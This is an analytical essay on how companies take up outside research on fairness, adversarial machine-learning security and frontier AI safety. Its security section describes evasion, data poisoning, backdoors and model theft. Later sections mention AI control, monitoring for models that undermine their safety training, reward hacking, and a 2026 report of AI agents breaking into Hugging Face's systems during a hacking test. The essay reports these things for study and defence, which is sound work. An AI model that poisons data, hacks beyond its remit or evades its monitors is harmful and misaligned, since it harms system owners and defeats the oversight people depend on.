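Participants contrasted this with accessibility, which concerns whether people with disabilities can use a product. Teams at one company refused to delay a release over accessibility problems until the company introduced formal checks. After that, they delayed releases even if only one person had raised the problem. Companies can therefore accept work that slows a release. Accessibility may have been easier, since its requirements are more specific and the law in many places enforces some of them. Several participants doubted that a checklist could do the same for fairness, because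 teams might tick the boxes without discussing the problem.

### What launch deadlines did to fairness work

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) examined how 33 practitioners from ten product teams at three companies worked when they had expert help. The researchers interviewed a manager on each team, then ran two 90-minute workshops to help that team plan a test of how well its product worked for different groups of people. The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged participants to keep planning in between.

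Seven teams completed both workshops. None had discussed the workshop topics between the two, although some had other fairness work under way. These teams were willing and had already started a plan, so the result suggests that interest and guidance are not enough to keep the work going. But with only seven teams, a 95% interval for the share of similar teams that would continue runs from zero to about 35%, and some teams might have returned to the plan later.

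Participants blamed pressure to release products quickly and in many places at once. One product manager, whose team was adding several languages at the same time, said that "the gas pedal is to the metal" and that anything that slowed the work would cause tension.

Deadlines also affected which groups teams chose to protect. Three of the seven teams considered fixing the easiest gaps first. A manager on one of them gave the example of British English, which the team could address quickly, though its speakers are unlikely to be the people whom such a product serves worst. On another team, which built fraud-detection software, one member said that the customer, a money-transfer company, defined the best measure of performance. Nobody had consulted the people whose payments the software might wrongly block. A company can therefore adopt a published test but apply it where it does little good.

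### The personal risk of pushing for fairness

Research from outside a company often depends on an employee who takes responsibility for getting it used. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied people in roughly this position. It draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former members of responsible-AI teams, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and industry events. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample probably leaves out the most cautious employees.

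Interviewees said their colleagues were mostly friendly but could ignore them, because the responsible-AI teams had no authority to change a product and had to persuade others to do it. One interviewee avoided the word "fairness" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another found that engineers who tried a fairness toolkit asked what score they had to reach. The toolkit did not specify one, and often neither the company nor the law had set a target.

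Frequent reorganisations undid some of this persuasion. One intern had three different managers in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had tried. An outside researcher can lose the only person at the company who understands the method and wants to use it.

Some employees also feared for their careers. One man, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch. He had no protection if he did so, and he was not senior enough to make the decision himself. Several interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who often felt a stronger duty to speak up. The interviews do not show how often companies punished anyone.

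Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director who did not work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that fairness issues rarely came up, even though academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Having a fairness team is therefore weak evidence that a company's product teams use fairness research.

Companies do not always act even on formal audits. In an earlier survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The share of recommendations that companies ignored could be lower, because an auditor would count toward the 80% even if only one of their 20 recommendations was rejected.

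More recent interviews suggest that some of these obstacles remain. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners in 23 countries and concludes that teams still need to agree with the people concerned on what fairness means in each case, and that they need suitable measures and a formal process.

### Published research and patents

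Publications and patents cover many more companies than interviews can. In 2024 Ahmed and colleagues reported that few AI companies published research on responsible AI and that company patents drew on little of this research. These findings fit the interviews, but companies can use research that never appears in their patents, as they can with security defences.

*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) identified relevant papers by their abstracts and matched their titles with references in US patents. It left out papers with fewer citations than years since publication. This is reasonable for studying influential work, but it probably makes the share of papers cited in patents higher than it would be for published research as a whole.

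### Whether a law created demand

Since companies often acted under outside pressure, a legal requirement might succeed where volunteers had failed. New York City provides a test. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to help decide whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers who use such a tool must do three things:

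- have an independent auditor test it for bias every year
- post the results publicly
- tell candidates that they use it.

Employers who break the law can face civil penalties.

The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 24 of 100 women (24%), the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The law requires this measurement but sets no minimum ratio, and an employer with a low ratio does not have to change the tool.

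*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify how auditors should get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Auditors can also leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as they disclose the choice.

The law did create some business for auditors. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their company, Eticas.ai, built to help employers comply. They date the audit requirement from 5 July 2023. But the demand was for a particular calculation, which an auditor can do without the newer methods in fairness research.

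It is hard to tell how many employers complied. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found few posted audits. A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use hiring software or may use software that the law doesn't cover. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, and outsiders usually can't see enough to check.

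If 10 out of 100 employers post an audit, the compliance rate is 10% if all 100 use a covered tool, but 50% if only 20 do. The number of posted audits therefore can't give a compliance rate unless someone also finds out which employers use the tools.

City officials had the same difficulty. New York State's Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. One company may account for several of these potential violations, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

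The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller says the department had particular trouble identifying non-compliance when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. An employer who ignored the law may therefore have been harder to catch than one who posted a flawed audit.

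The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 that they might face stricter enforcement. The record up to mid-2025 mainly reflects a narrow law that the city enforced poorly. A stricter law could create more demand for fairness research, especially if it required employers to fix the problems auditors found.

### Which barriers a researcher can remove

None of these studies tracked how many companies adopted a particular published method, so they don't show what share of companies adopt one or how long adoption usually takes. The survey by Holstein and colleagues suggests a rough upper limit on the adoption of methods that correct a known problem. Only 21% of respondents said their team had tried to fix a fairness problem by any means, and most of those teams had collected more data. The share using any particular published algorithm was presumably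 much lower. However, the survey dates from 2018, and the 21% may leave out teams that used an algorithm as a precaution, without having found a problem.

The studies are more useful for separating the barriers that a researcher can remove from those that only a company or regulator can.

| Barrier | Example | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit | A test needs each person's ethnicity, but the company has figures only for whole schools or regions | The researcher |
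| Missing guidance | A team searches the literature but finds no measure suited to its kind of product | The researcher |
| Cost of use | A team waits two weeks to learn whether it has collected enough data | The researcher, in part |
| No owner | 11 of 26 interviewees did the work as volunteers | The company |
| Weak incentives | 36% of survey respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all | The company or a regulator |
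| No time | None of seven teams continued their planning between workshops | The company or a regulator |

Some of these barriers affect one another. A test that takes an hour needs less support from a manager than one that takes a month, so researchers can ease both the lack of time and the lack of support by making tests faster. They can also give better evidence to employees who argue for fairness work inside the company. A manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that a hundred examples of the same failure would make it much easier to persuade coworkers to fix it.

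Public criticism can make a company act, but it can also make employees less willing to work with outsiders. Some of the people Holstein and colleagues approached distrusted researchers because other researchers had built careers on criticising companies' products without helping to improve them.

Redesigning a fairness test can help only companies that have someone to run it. Suppose that 30 out of 100 companies have an employee with the time and authority to run a new test, but only 10 of those 30 have the data it needs. If the researcher redesigns the test to work with data that all 30 have, the number of companies that can use it rises from 10 to 30. The other 70 will still have nobody to run it until a manager assigns the work or a regulator requires it.

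## How companies responded to research on attacking machine-learning models

Adversarial machine learning, a branch of security, studies how someone could deliberately make a model fail, extract information from it or steal its commercial value. As with fairness research, adoption depends on the people who build models inside companies. They would have to install the defences, but they are often data scientists with no security training. Studies published between 2020 and 2023 found that few companies had such defences, and some researchers think the companies had good reasons for not having them.

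### Three attacks on a fraud detector

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misjudges it. If a bank trains a model on past payments to flag likely fraud, an adversarial example would be a fraudulent payment disguised to look normal to the model. Researchers also call this kind of attack evasion. Much of the research uses images, where changes that a person would hardly notice can make a model mistake a cat for a dog.

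In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data used to train a model, perhaps by getting fraudulent payments recorded as genuine, so that the finished model misses similar fraud. In a variant called a backdoor, the model works normally unless an input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

In model theft, a rival collects enough of the model's answers to build a copy without paying to develop one.

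Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a famous early case of poisoning. It learned from its conversations with Twitter users, some of whom sent it abusive messages. It began posting harmful tweets within 24 hours, and Microsoft suspended it.

Researchers have proposed defences against all three attacks, such as training a model on altered inputs so that it learns to handle them, or screening out suspicious inputs. *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) explains that many early defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Later defences came with mathematical guarantees, but often made models less accurate or required them to be larger. Companies considering these defences therefore had less reliable options than the engineers who added stack canaries to compilers.

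### Defences at 28 organisations in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their models. At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity.

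All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems was important to the business. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they did not have the right tools and three said they secured their models. The paper's introduction gives the number without the right tools as 25 of 28, possibly because it includes three government bodies that did not answer properly. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of the field, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

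One security analyst was far more worried about phishing emails and malware than about attacks on models, which the analyst said looked "futuristic". When interviewers asked which attack would do the most damage, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and only two chose adversarial examples, one of the main subjects of research in the field.

Some organisations left it to their suppliers to adopt the research. Many security analysts assumed that popular free libraries such as TensorFlow already protected the models built with them. Ten organisations bought machine learning as a service from companies such as Amazon or Google, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

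The sample had no start-ups and a large share of security-conscious organisations, so probably fewer than three in 25 of all companies had defences in 2020.

### How often practitioners had seen an attack

Some companies may have no defences because attacks are rare. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people, most of whom worked with machine learning in companies. Twenty-four of them (17%) said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows, but when asked what had happened, only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning. The others described data breaches or ordinary computer crime, or gave too little detail to classify.

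Two of those five cases were errors in the image recognition of autonomous vehicles, and the respondents were not sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the clearest case, which needed no technical skill, employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

The 95% interval for the 3.6% figure is about 2% to 8%. The rate among people in industry may be slightly higher, because 35 respondents were academics without industry experience.

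About half of the respondents thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17% thought it likely. Many of those who considered a particular attack irrelevant gave reasons specific to their own systems. The most common reason for considering poisoning irrelevant was that outsiders could not reach the training data. One respondent's organisation collected all its data in its own clinical studies. Another respondent did not worry about model theft because the company continually updated its model and an old copy would have little value.

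### Why practitioners had not installed defences

Mink and colleagues wanted to know what stopped potential users from adopting the research. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Their advertisement did not mention security, so their sample was less likely than those in the fairness interviews to favour people already interested in the subject.

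Mink and colleagues report that nearly half of their participants did not know about attacks on models and that only one had put a defence in place. Only one had tested a model for vulnerability to such attacks before release, and none monitored deployed models for signs of an attack.

Some of those who had heard of the attacks misunderstood them. One participant's company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet. He dismissed the threat because he believed an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, but an attacker can often construct them without any inside access.

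Some participants saw the loss of accuracy as a serious objection. One, who worked on financial models, said banks would not accept a less accurate model because errors cost them money. Others would accept some loss of accuracy if the threat was serious enough. Participants also described obstacles that occur in fairness work, including a lack of time and no one clearly responsible for the task.

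When asked where they would look for a defence, many participants named the libraries and cloud platforms they already used. None knew of any defence tools, although several had existed for years. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues had listed three free toolkits for testing models against attacks and noted that TensorFlow's own security guidance linked to testing tools.

Some ordinary security practices are also hard to apply to modern machine learning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points to the difficulty of checking for invalid inputs and updating software to fix a flaw. A model's mistake can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code, the way a buffer overflow can.

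These interviews date from 2023 or earlier, and practice may have changed since. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey of only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. That fits the earlier findings but gives little evidence of how many companies have defences in 2026.

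### What researchers assumed and what companies allowed

Low uptake is less surprising if researchers study attacks that could not happen at most companies. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such attacks were realistic by comparing the assumptions in published attacks with the systems practitioners described. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of the questionnaire. The study excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results mainly describe companies that build or adapt their own models.

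| What the attacker needs | Assumption in published research | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the training data to alter | 10–30% of the data in 13 of 16 poisoning papers | Under 11% took that share of their data from public sources; 30% took none |
| Chances to query the model | 100–1,000 queries in 8 of 11 evasion papers | 5% allowed outsiders that many; 52% allowed fewer or none; 24% allowed more |
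| Access to the model's internal workings as well as its inputs | Required for one common type of evasion | 4% gave outsiders both |

The second row makes the mismatch look larger than it is. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million, so the 24% are exposed too, even though they fall outside the range researchers usually study. About a fifth of respondents did not answer this question, and the true share could be higher.

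The poisoning figures are harder to interpret, because data from a public source is not necessarily easy for an attacker to alter. But an attacker may not need access to a company's data. Almost half of the respondents (48%) took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data, and such a model could already contain a backdoor.

All six types of attack in the comparison were possible against some of the respondents' systems. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have too much access, and recommend more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries or less than 10% of the training data. A defence designed for those conditions would be relevant to more companies.

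### When ignoring the research makes sense

The title of a 2023 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, sums up the case against much of this research. A gradient shows how a model's output would change if someone slightly changed each part of the input. Many published attacks use gradients to find the smallest change that will fool the model. In their 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues cite the paper to support their claims that real attacks have not so far required the complexity found in academic work and that any threat assessment should consider cost.

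These claims support an argument that companies are often right not to use this research. Attackers want money or access and choose the easiest way to get it, which is usually a phishing email or simple trial and error, and rarely an optimised change to an image. A company that defends its models against such changes therefore pays for protection it does not need, may also make the models less accurate, and has less to spend on the threats it does face.

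Suppose the defence would cost the bank $50,000 a year and stop every attack. If the bank has a 2% chance of an attack each year, and an attack would cost it $1 million, its expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 a year. The defence costs more than twice as much as it saves, so the bank is right to refuse it.

Some people in the security industry had already made a similar complaint. *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 talk at the large security conference Black Hat, says in its abstract that hype had reduced discussion to comparisons of blueberry muffins and chihuahuas, and that the recommended defences were poorly matched to real threats.

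The argument has limits, because simple attacks on models can still do damage. Users corrupted the chatbot Tay without computing any gradients. Mink and colleagues also cite attackers who poisoned the malware detector of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, and others who fooled the facial recognition of the Chinese financial company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. These cases are a reason to study simple attacks, and they don't justify leaving models undefended.

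It is also doubtful that most companies had weighed the threat and decided against a defence. Nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had never heard of the threat. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between practitioners' knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had to their models or training data. If companies were restricting access in response to these attacks, one would expect some link. More likely, many systems are hard to attack as a side effect of how the business works.

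### Waiting for a loss

The opposing view is that companies neglect a threat until it has harmed them. Microsoft's history supports this view. In July 2001, more than three years after the StackGuard paper was published, the Code Red worm spread through a buffer overflow in the company's web server software. According to Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months in early 2002 so that its engineers could fix known security flaws.

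Microsoft acted after an attack on its products, years after the relevant research was available. Its work grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of routine checks that other companies later copied. Kumar and colleagues report that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new process. One company's reaction also cannot show how companies usually behave.

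The survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues offers broader but weaker evidence. It asked which of seven protective measures each organisation had, and organisations that had already experienced an attack or other circumvention tended to have more of them. The attacks may have prompted the measures, but organisations with more safeguards may also notice more attacks. The examples given are general precautions, such as documentation and incident-response plans, so the result doesn't show that being attacked leads companies to adopt defences from research papers.

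Waiting can be sensible for a company but bad for everyone else. If a successful attack on the bank would also cost its customers $3 million, the total expected harm is 0.02 × $4,000,000 = $80,000 a year. The $50,000 defence would then be worth buying for the bank and its customers together, but it would reduce the bank's own expected losses by only $20,000. Bliss and colleagues described the same problem in computer security.

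The bank also does not know that the chance of an attack is 2%. If it suffered an attack and raised its estimate to 10%, its own expected loss would be $100,000 a year and it would buy the defence. Until then it has to rely on reports of attacks elsewhere. Those reports may understate the number of attacks, because someone has to notice an attack before reporting it, and none of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed were monitoring for one. The low number of known incidents is therefore weaker support for doing nothing than it first appears.

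### Too few defences, or too few that companies can use

In the May 2026 position paper *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang blames the research community for part of the problem. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research by whether their main contribution was an attack or a defence. After removing duplicates, he counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. The average ratio was 2.15 in 15 other surveys for which he could calculate one.

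The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review of a particular type of attack cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before duplicates are removed, the overall ratio is 1.4, but it falls to 1.1 without the first review and rises to 1.9 without the second. Most of the 16 reviews cite more attack papers than defence papers, but the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

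Zhang gives a convincing reason for the imbalance between research on attacks and research on defences. Attacks are easier to publish because an attack paper has to show only that one system fails under one set of conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who know about it, without making the model much slower or less accurate.

A rival explanation, which Zhang discusses at length, is that the field has enough defences but is poor at turning them into working protection. Many defences add cost or delay, reduce performance, or require hardware changes, and more papers would not solve these problems. *Bridging the Gap* (Wan, Saxe and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar problem in research on using AI to find software flaws, where only about a quarter of 55 papers came with a publicly available tool.

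Zhang accepts that translation is part of the problem, but argues that companies' private engineering cannot replace public research because others can't examine it or build on it. In his conclusion, he calls for investment in both.

The evidence on uptake favours the translation view. Researchers had published hundreds of defences, yet practitioners in 2023 did not know of any tool they could import. As with the 49 checkers for timing leaks, one more paper would probably have changed little for them. The exception is a threat that existing defences do not stop, where researchers have to develop better defences before anyone can package them as tools.

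Zhang also warns that the public record may understate what companies do. One review in his sample found no industry defences against several forms of model theft. Companies have good reasons to keep such defences secret, so the finding does not prove that none exist. Interviews can miss them too, because a data scientist may not know what the security team has installed. Unpublished work makes it even harder to judge the developers of the most capable models.

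### What non-use says about a defence

Researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples in neural networks by 2014. In 2020, only three of 25 organisations said they secured their models (12%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 30%). In 2023, only one of 21 practitioners had a defence in place (5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 23%).

Both figures count the use of any defence. Any given company must be much less likely to use a particular published method, since there are hundreds of methods and few users. The chance that at least one company uses it could be higher, but none of these studies tracked individual methods.

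A low adoption rate helps predict whether companies will adopt a similar defence, but how much it counts against the defence itself depends on why they did not use it. People who have never heard of a method have not judged it. A company that keeps all its training data in-house may be right to ignore poisoning, but its decision is a poor guide for a company that trains on data from the public internet. A bank that rejects a defence because it makes the model less accurate has found a real weakness, which the method's designers could try to fix.

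Hardly anyone in these studies had got as far as testing a defence and then dropping it, which would have been more informative.

A defence can also be worth developing before anyone wants it. A company that starts looking for protection after an attack cannot wait the eight years or so that stack canaries took to reach the main GCC compiler. This justifies some research on attacks that nobody yet carries out, if there is good reason to expect them. Researchers who make this argument should say what would make the attack cheap or profitable enough for someone to try, and should not expect many companies to adopt the defence until that happens.

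## Whether the record carries over to frontier AI developers

Most of the organisations that lacked defences for their models in 2020 were in fields such as finance and health care, and few of them knew the research well. Frontier developers build general-purpose models and employ people to study how those models could cause harm. They also race a few rivals to release the next model. Some of these differences make frontier developers more likely to adopt outside research than companies were in security and fairness, and others make them less likely.

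| Difference from the earlier fields | Effect on uptake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of companies train the strongest models | Up for the number of people protected; unclear for the chance that any company adopts | Arithmetic |
| Developers employ safety researchers | Up, mostly for trials | Publication counts and an interview |
| Staff move between outside groups and developers | Up for well-connected groups | Individual careers |
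| Some methods take less than a day to try | Up for trials | One experiment |
| Incidents and public promises create demand | Up, mostly for evaluations | Company announcements and press reports |
| Outsiders cannot study the strongest models closely | Down | Researchers' accounts |
| Results on small models may not hold on large ones | Down by an unknown amount | One experiment, partly reassuring |
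| Developers do unpublished work of their own | Down, especially for counterfactual effect | Conflicting staff accounts |
| Competition penalises cost | Down for costly methods; up for methods that improve the product | An interview and the security record |
| AI systems can now devise training methods | Down for new training methods | One experiment |

The evidence suggests whether each of these differences raises or lowers the adoption rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

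### A few companies with their own safety researchers

A method that one frontier developer adopts can protect far more people than one adopted by a typical website in the password audit. But there are fewer frontier developers, so a method has fewer chances of being adopted. If six developers each had a 10% chance of adopting a method and decided independently, the chance that at least one would adopt it would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With 120 companies, it would be almost certain. In practice, developers' decisions are related, since a method that is too slow for one is probably too slow for the others. If all six always decided alike, the chance would be only 10%. One advantage of having so few developers is that a research group can realistically talk to someone at every company that matters.

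Outside researchers can also find people at frontier AI developers who understand their work. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models. He told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the company's safety team has considerable freedom to choose what it works on. He thinks outside researchers should aim to produce evidence convincing enough for such a team to spend time on a method. Getting the method into a production model is much harder.

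In the invented record of 100 methods, developers knew of only 40, and 3 lasted. If they had known of all 100 and the later steps had worked at the same rates, 7.5 would have lasted.

People also move between outside groups and developers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, came from frontier developers. Nanda has mentored about 50 junior researchers, of whom about seven now work at frontier companies. Such contacts probably help, as industry co-authors appeared to in medicine. But Transformer describes the field as concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. It also reports that researchers find it easier to work with people they already know, so a doctoral student elsewhere would probably benefit less.

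### What it takes to use a method in a product

According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about four things:

- whether the method solves a problem that matters to them
- whether it has side effects, such as worse performance
- how much it adds to the cost of running the model
- how much work it takes to build into the existing system.

He says that academic papers often omit checks for side effects. Suppose people send a model 100 million prompts a day, and 1,000 of them are attempts to commit a cybercrime. A monitor that catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts would flag about a million harmless prompts a day along with 900 real attempts. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. A developer could hardly block every flagged prompt, even though the monitor may look accurate in a paper.

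Building a method into a system can also take much more effort than running it. Anthropic once made a version of its model Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, by strengthening one concept inside the model. Nanda imagines doing the same with the concept of ethical behaviour in Google's model, Gemini. This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to change highly optimised code that many other teams use, and those teams would worry that the change would break their work. Teams object less to a separate program that only reads the model's finished text. PointGuard and write integrity testing had similar problems with existing code.

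Competition makes developers sensitive to running costs, much as software makers avoided defences that noticeably slowed their programs. But competition can favour a safety method that also improves the product. Nanda's example is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task properly. Customers dislike this too, so a developer has a commercial reason to stop it.

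A developer might then solve the problem without outside help. Nanda answers that companies miss many useful opportunities because their staff are busy. When a problem becomes urgent, companies usually add training data to correct it. This often works, but he does not expect it to work for deception. If he is right, an outside group that has prepared a better method in advance can still help.

### Research on models that outsiders cannot open

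The StackGuard team could add canaries to GCC because anyone could read and change the compiler's source code, but frontier developers keep their strongest models closed. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only the companies have records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents and results of internal tests. Transformer notes that access also varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more access than academics.

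Outsiders often test their methods on smaller models that anyone can download, and a developer may reasonably doubt that the results apply to its own models. An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 offers some reassurance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to devise training methods for small public models with about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The methods were meant to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery of the user and compliance with harmful requests. An agent could train a model with a new method in about 30 minutes on one processor.

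For each failure, the best method improved the model's result on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvement also held when the team applied the method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, so training methods of this kind can still work after at least a modest increase in scale. However, these models were still far smaller than a frontier model, and the team did not check whether the gains would last through long further training on other tasks. A method that changes a model's internal workings might also transfer less well than one that only adds training data.

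### When developers automate the research

The same experiment raises the possibility that developers will need fewer ideas from outside. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. For all seven, the agents' best method outperformed the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

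Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers could not revise an idea after submitting it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high. The team adds that researchers at frontier companies might have done better than the 28 who took part.

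Cost may matter more to a developer than whether the agents or the researchers did better. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours each would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

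Published research still contributed to the agents' work. They began by reviewing the literature, and many of their methods were variations on earlier ones. For instance, 95% of their methods for reducing power-seeking trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly with direct preference optimisation, a technique that Stanford University researchers published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run, the agents achieved 21% of the possible safety improvement, down from 29%. This result is only suggestive because they compared a single run of each kind.

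Automation therefore reduces the value of some outside work more than others. Developers are probably less likely to adopt a new variation on a familiar training method than they would have been in 2024, because they can generate and test many such variations themselves. But the agents could only work on failures that someone had already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

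Anthropic has also tried the approach on one of its own models. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An outside group could not have run this test because it did not have the early version.

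### What developers publish and what they keep to themselves

Strauss and colleagues counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 383 came from five large AI companies and 795 from six American universities. The companies worked mostly on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only academics still gave much attention to bias and ethics.

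Outside researchers who work on training or testing have expert readers at the developers but also compete with them. Those who work on bias face less competition, but may find that nobody at the company has time for the subject, as many fairness researchers did.

These counts do not give a full picture of the field. They leave out non-profit groups unless their staff wrote papers with one of the 11 institutions, and a company that publishes nothing on a subject may still be working on it.

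Strauss and colleagues drew on a smaller review of company papers that Delaney, Guest and Williams made in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. The review covered fewer than 100 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its search missed some relevant work. It found no papers on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its makers. Redwood Research, a non-profit, had set out the idea in 2023. By late 2026 OpenAI was planning its second exercise with METR to test monitors for such behaviour. A lack of company papers on a topic is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will want that work two years later.

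Some safety research inside the companies never becomes public. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, suggests that much of the explanation is innocent. Writing a good paper takes time, and many engineering improvements do not seem new enough to publish. Less innocently, a developer might want to be the only one that customers consider safe, or might hide an effective method so that critics don't ask why the company isn't paying to use it.

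Staff give conflicting accounts of how much safety research their companies publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on catastrophic risks was published. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a larger body of work on practical problems such as abuse and hate speech. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind delayed papers of strategic importance by six months. Two Anthropic researchers said they were largely free to publish but had to weigh the effort involved.

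These accounts come from a few individuals, so they cannot show how much work stays private. But they make it likely that some outside groups spend months on a method that a developer already has. The developer would then have no reason to adopt the outside work, and any apparent uptake would have happened without it.

### Demand after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Other incidents became public afterwards. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside assessment. Like Microsoft after the Code Red worm, the developers acted once the harm was public.

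Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a team from METR had started work inside the company (*An update on independent evaluators*). Reuters reported that the six-person team has office space and access to internal systems (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has more limited access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

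A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safety training or monitoring. Apollo had already tested training that OpenAI designed to prevent such behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

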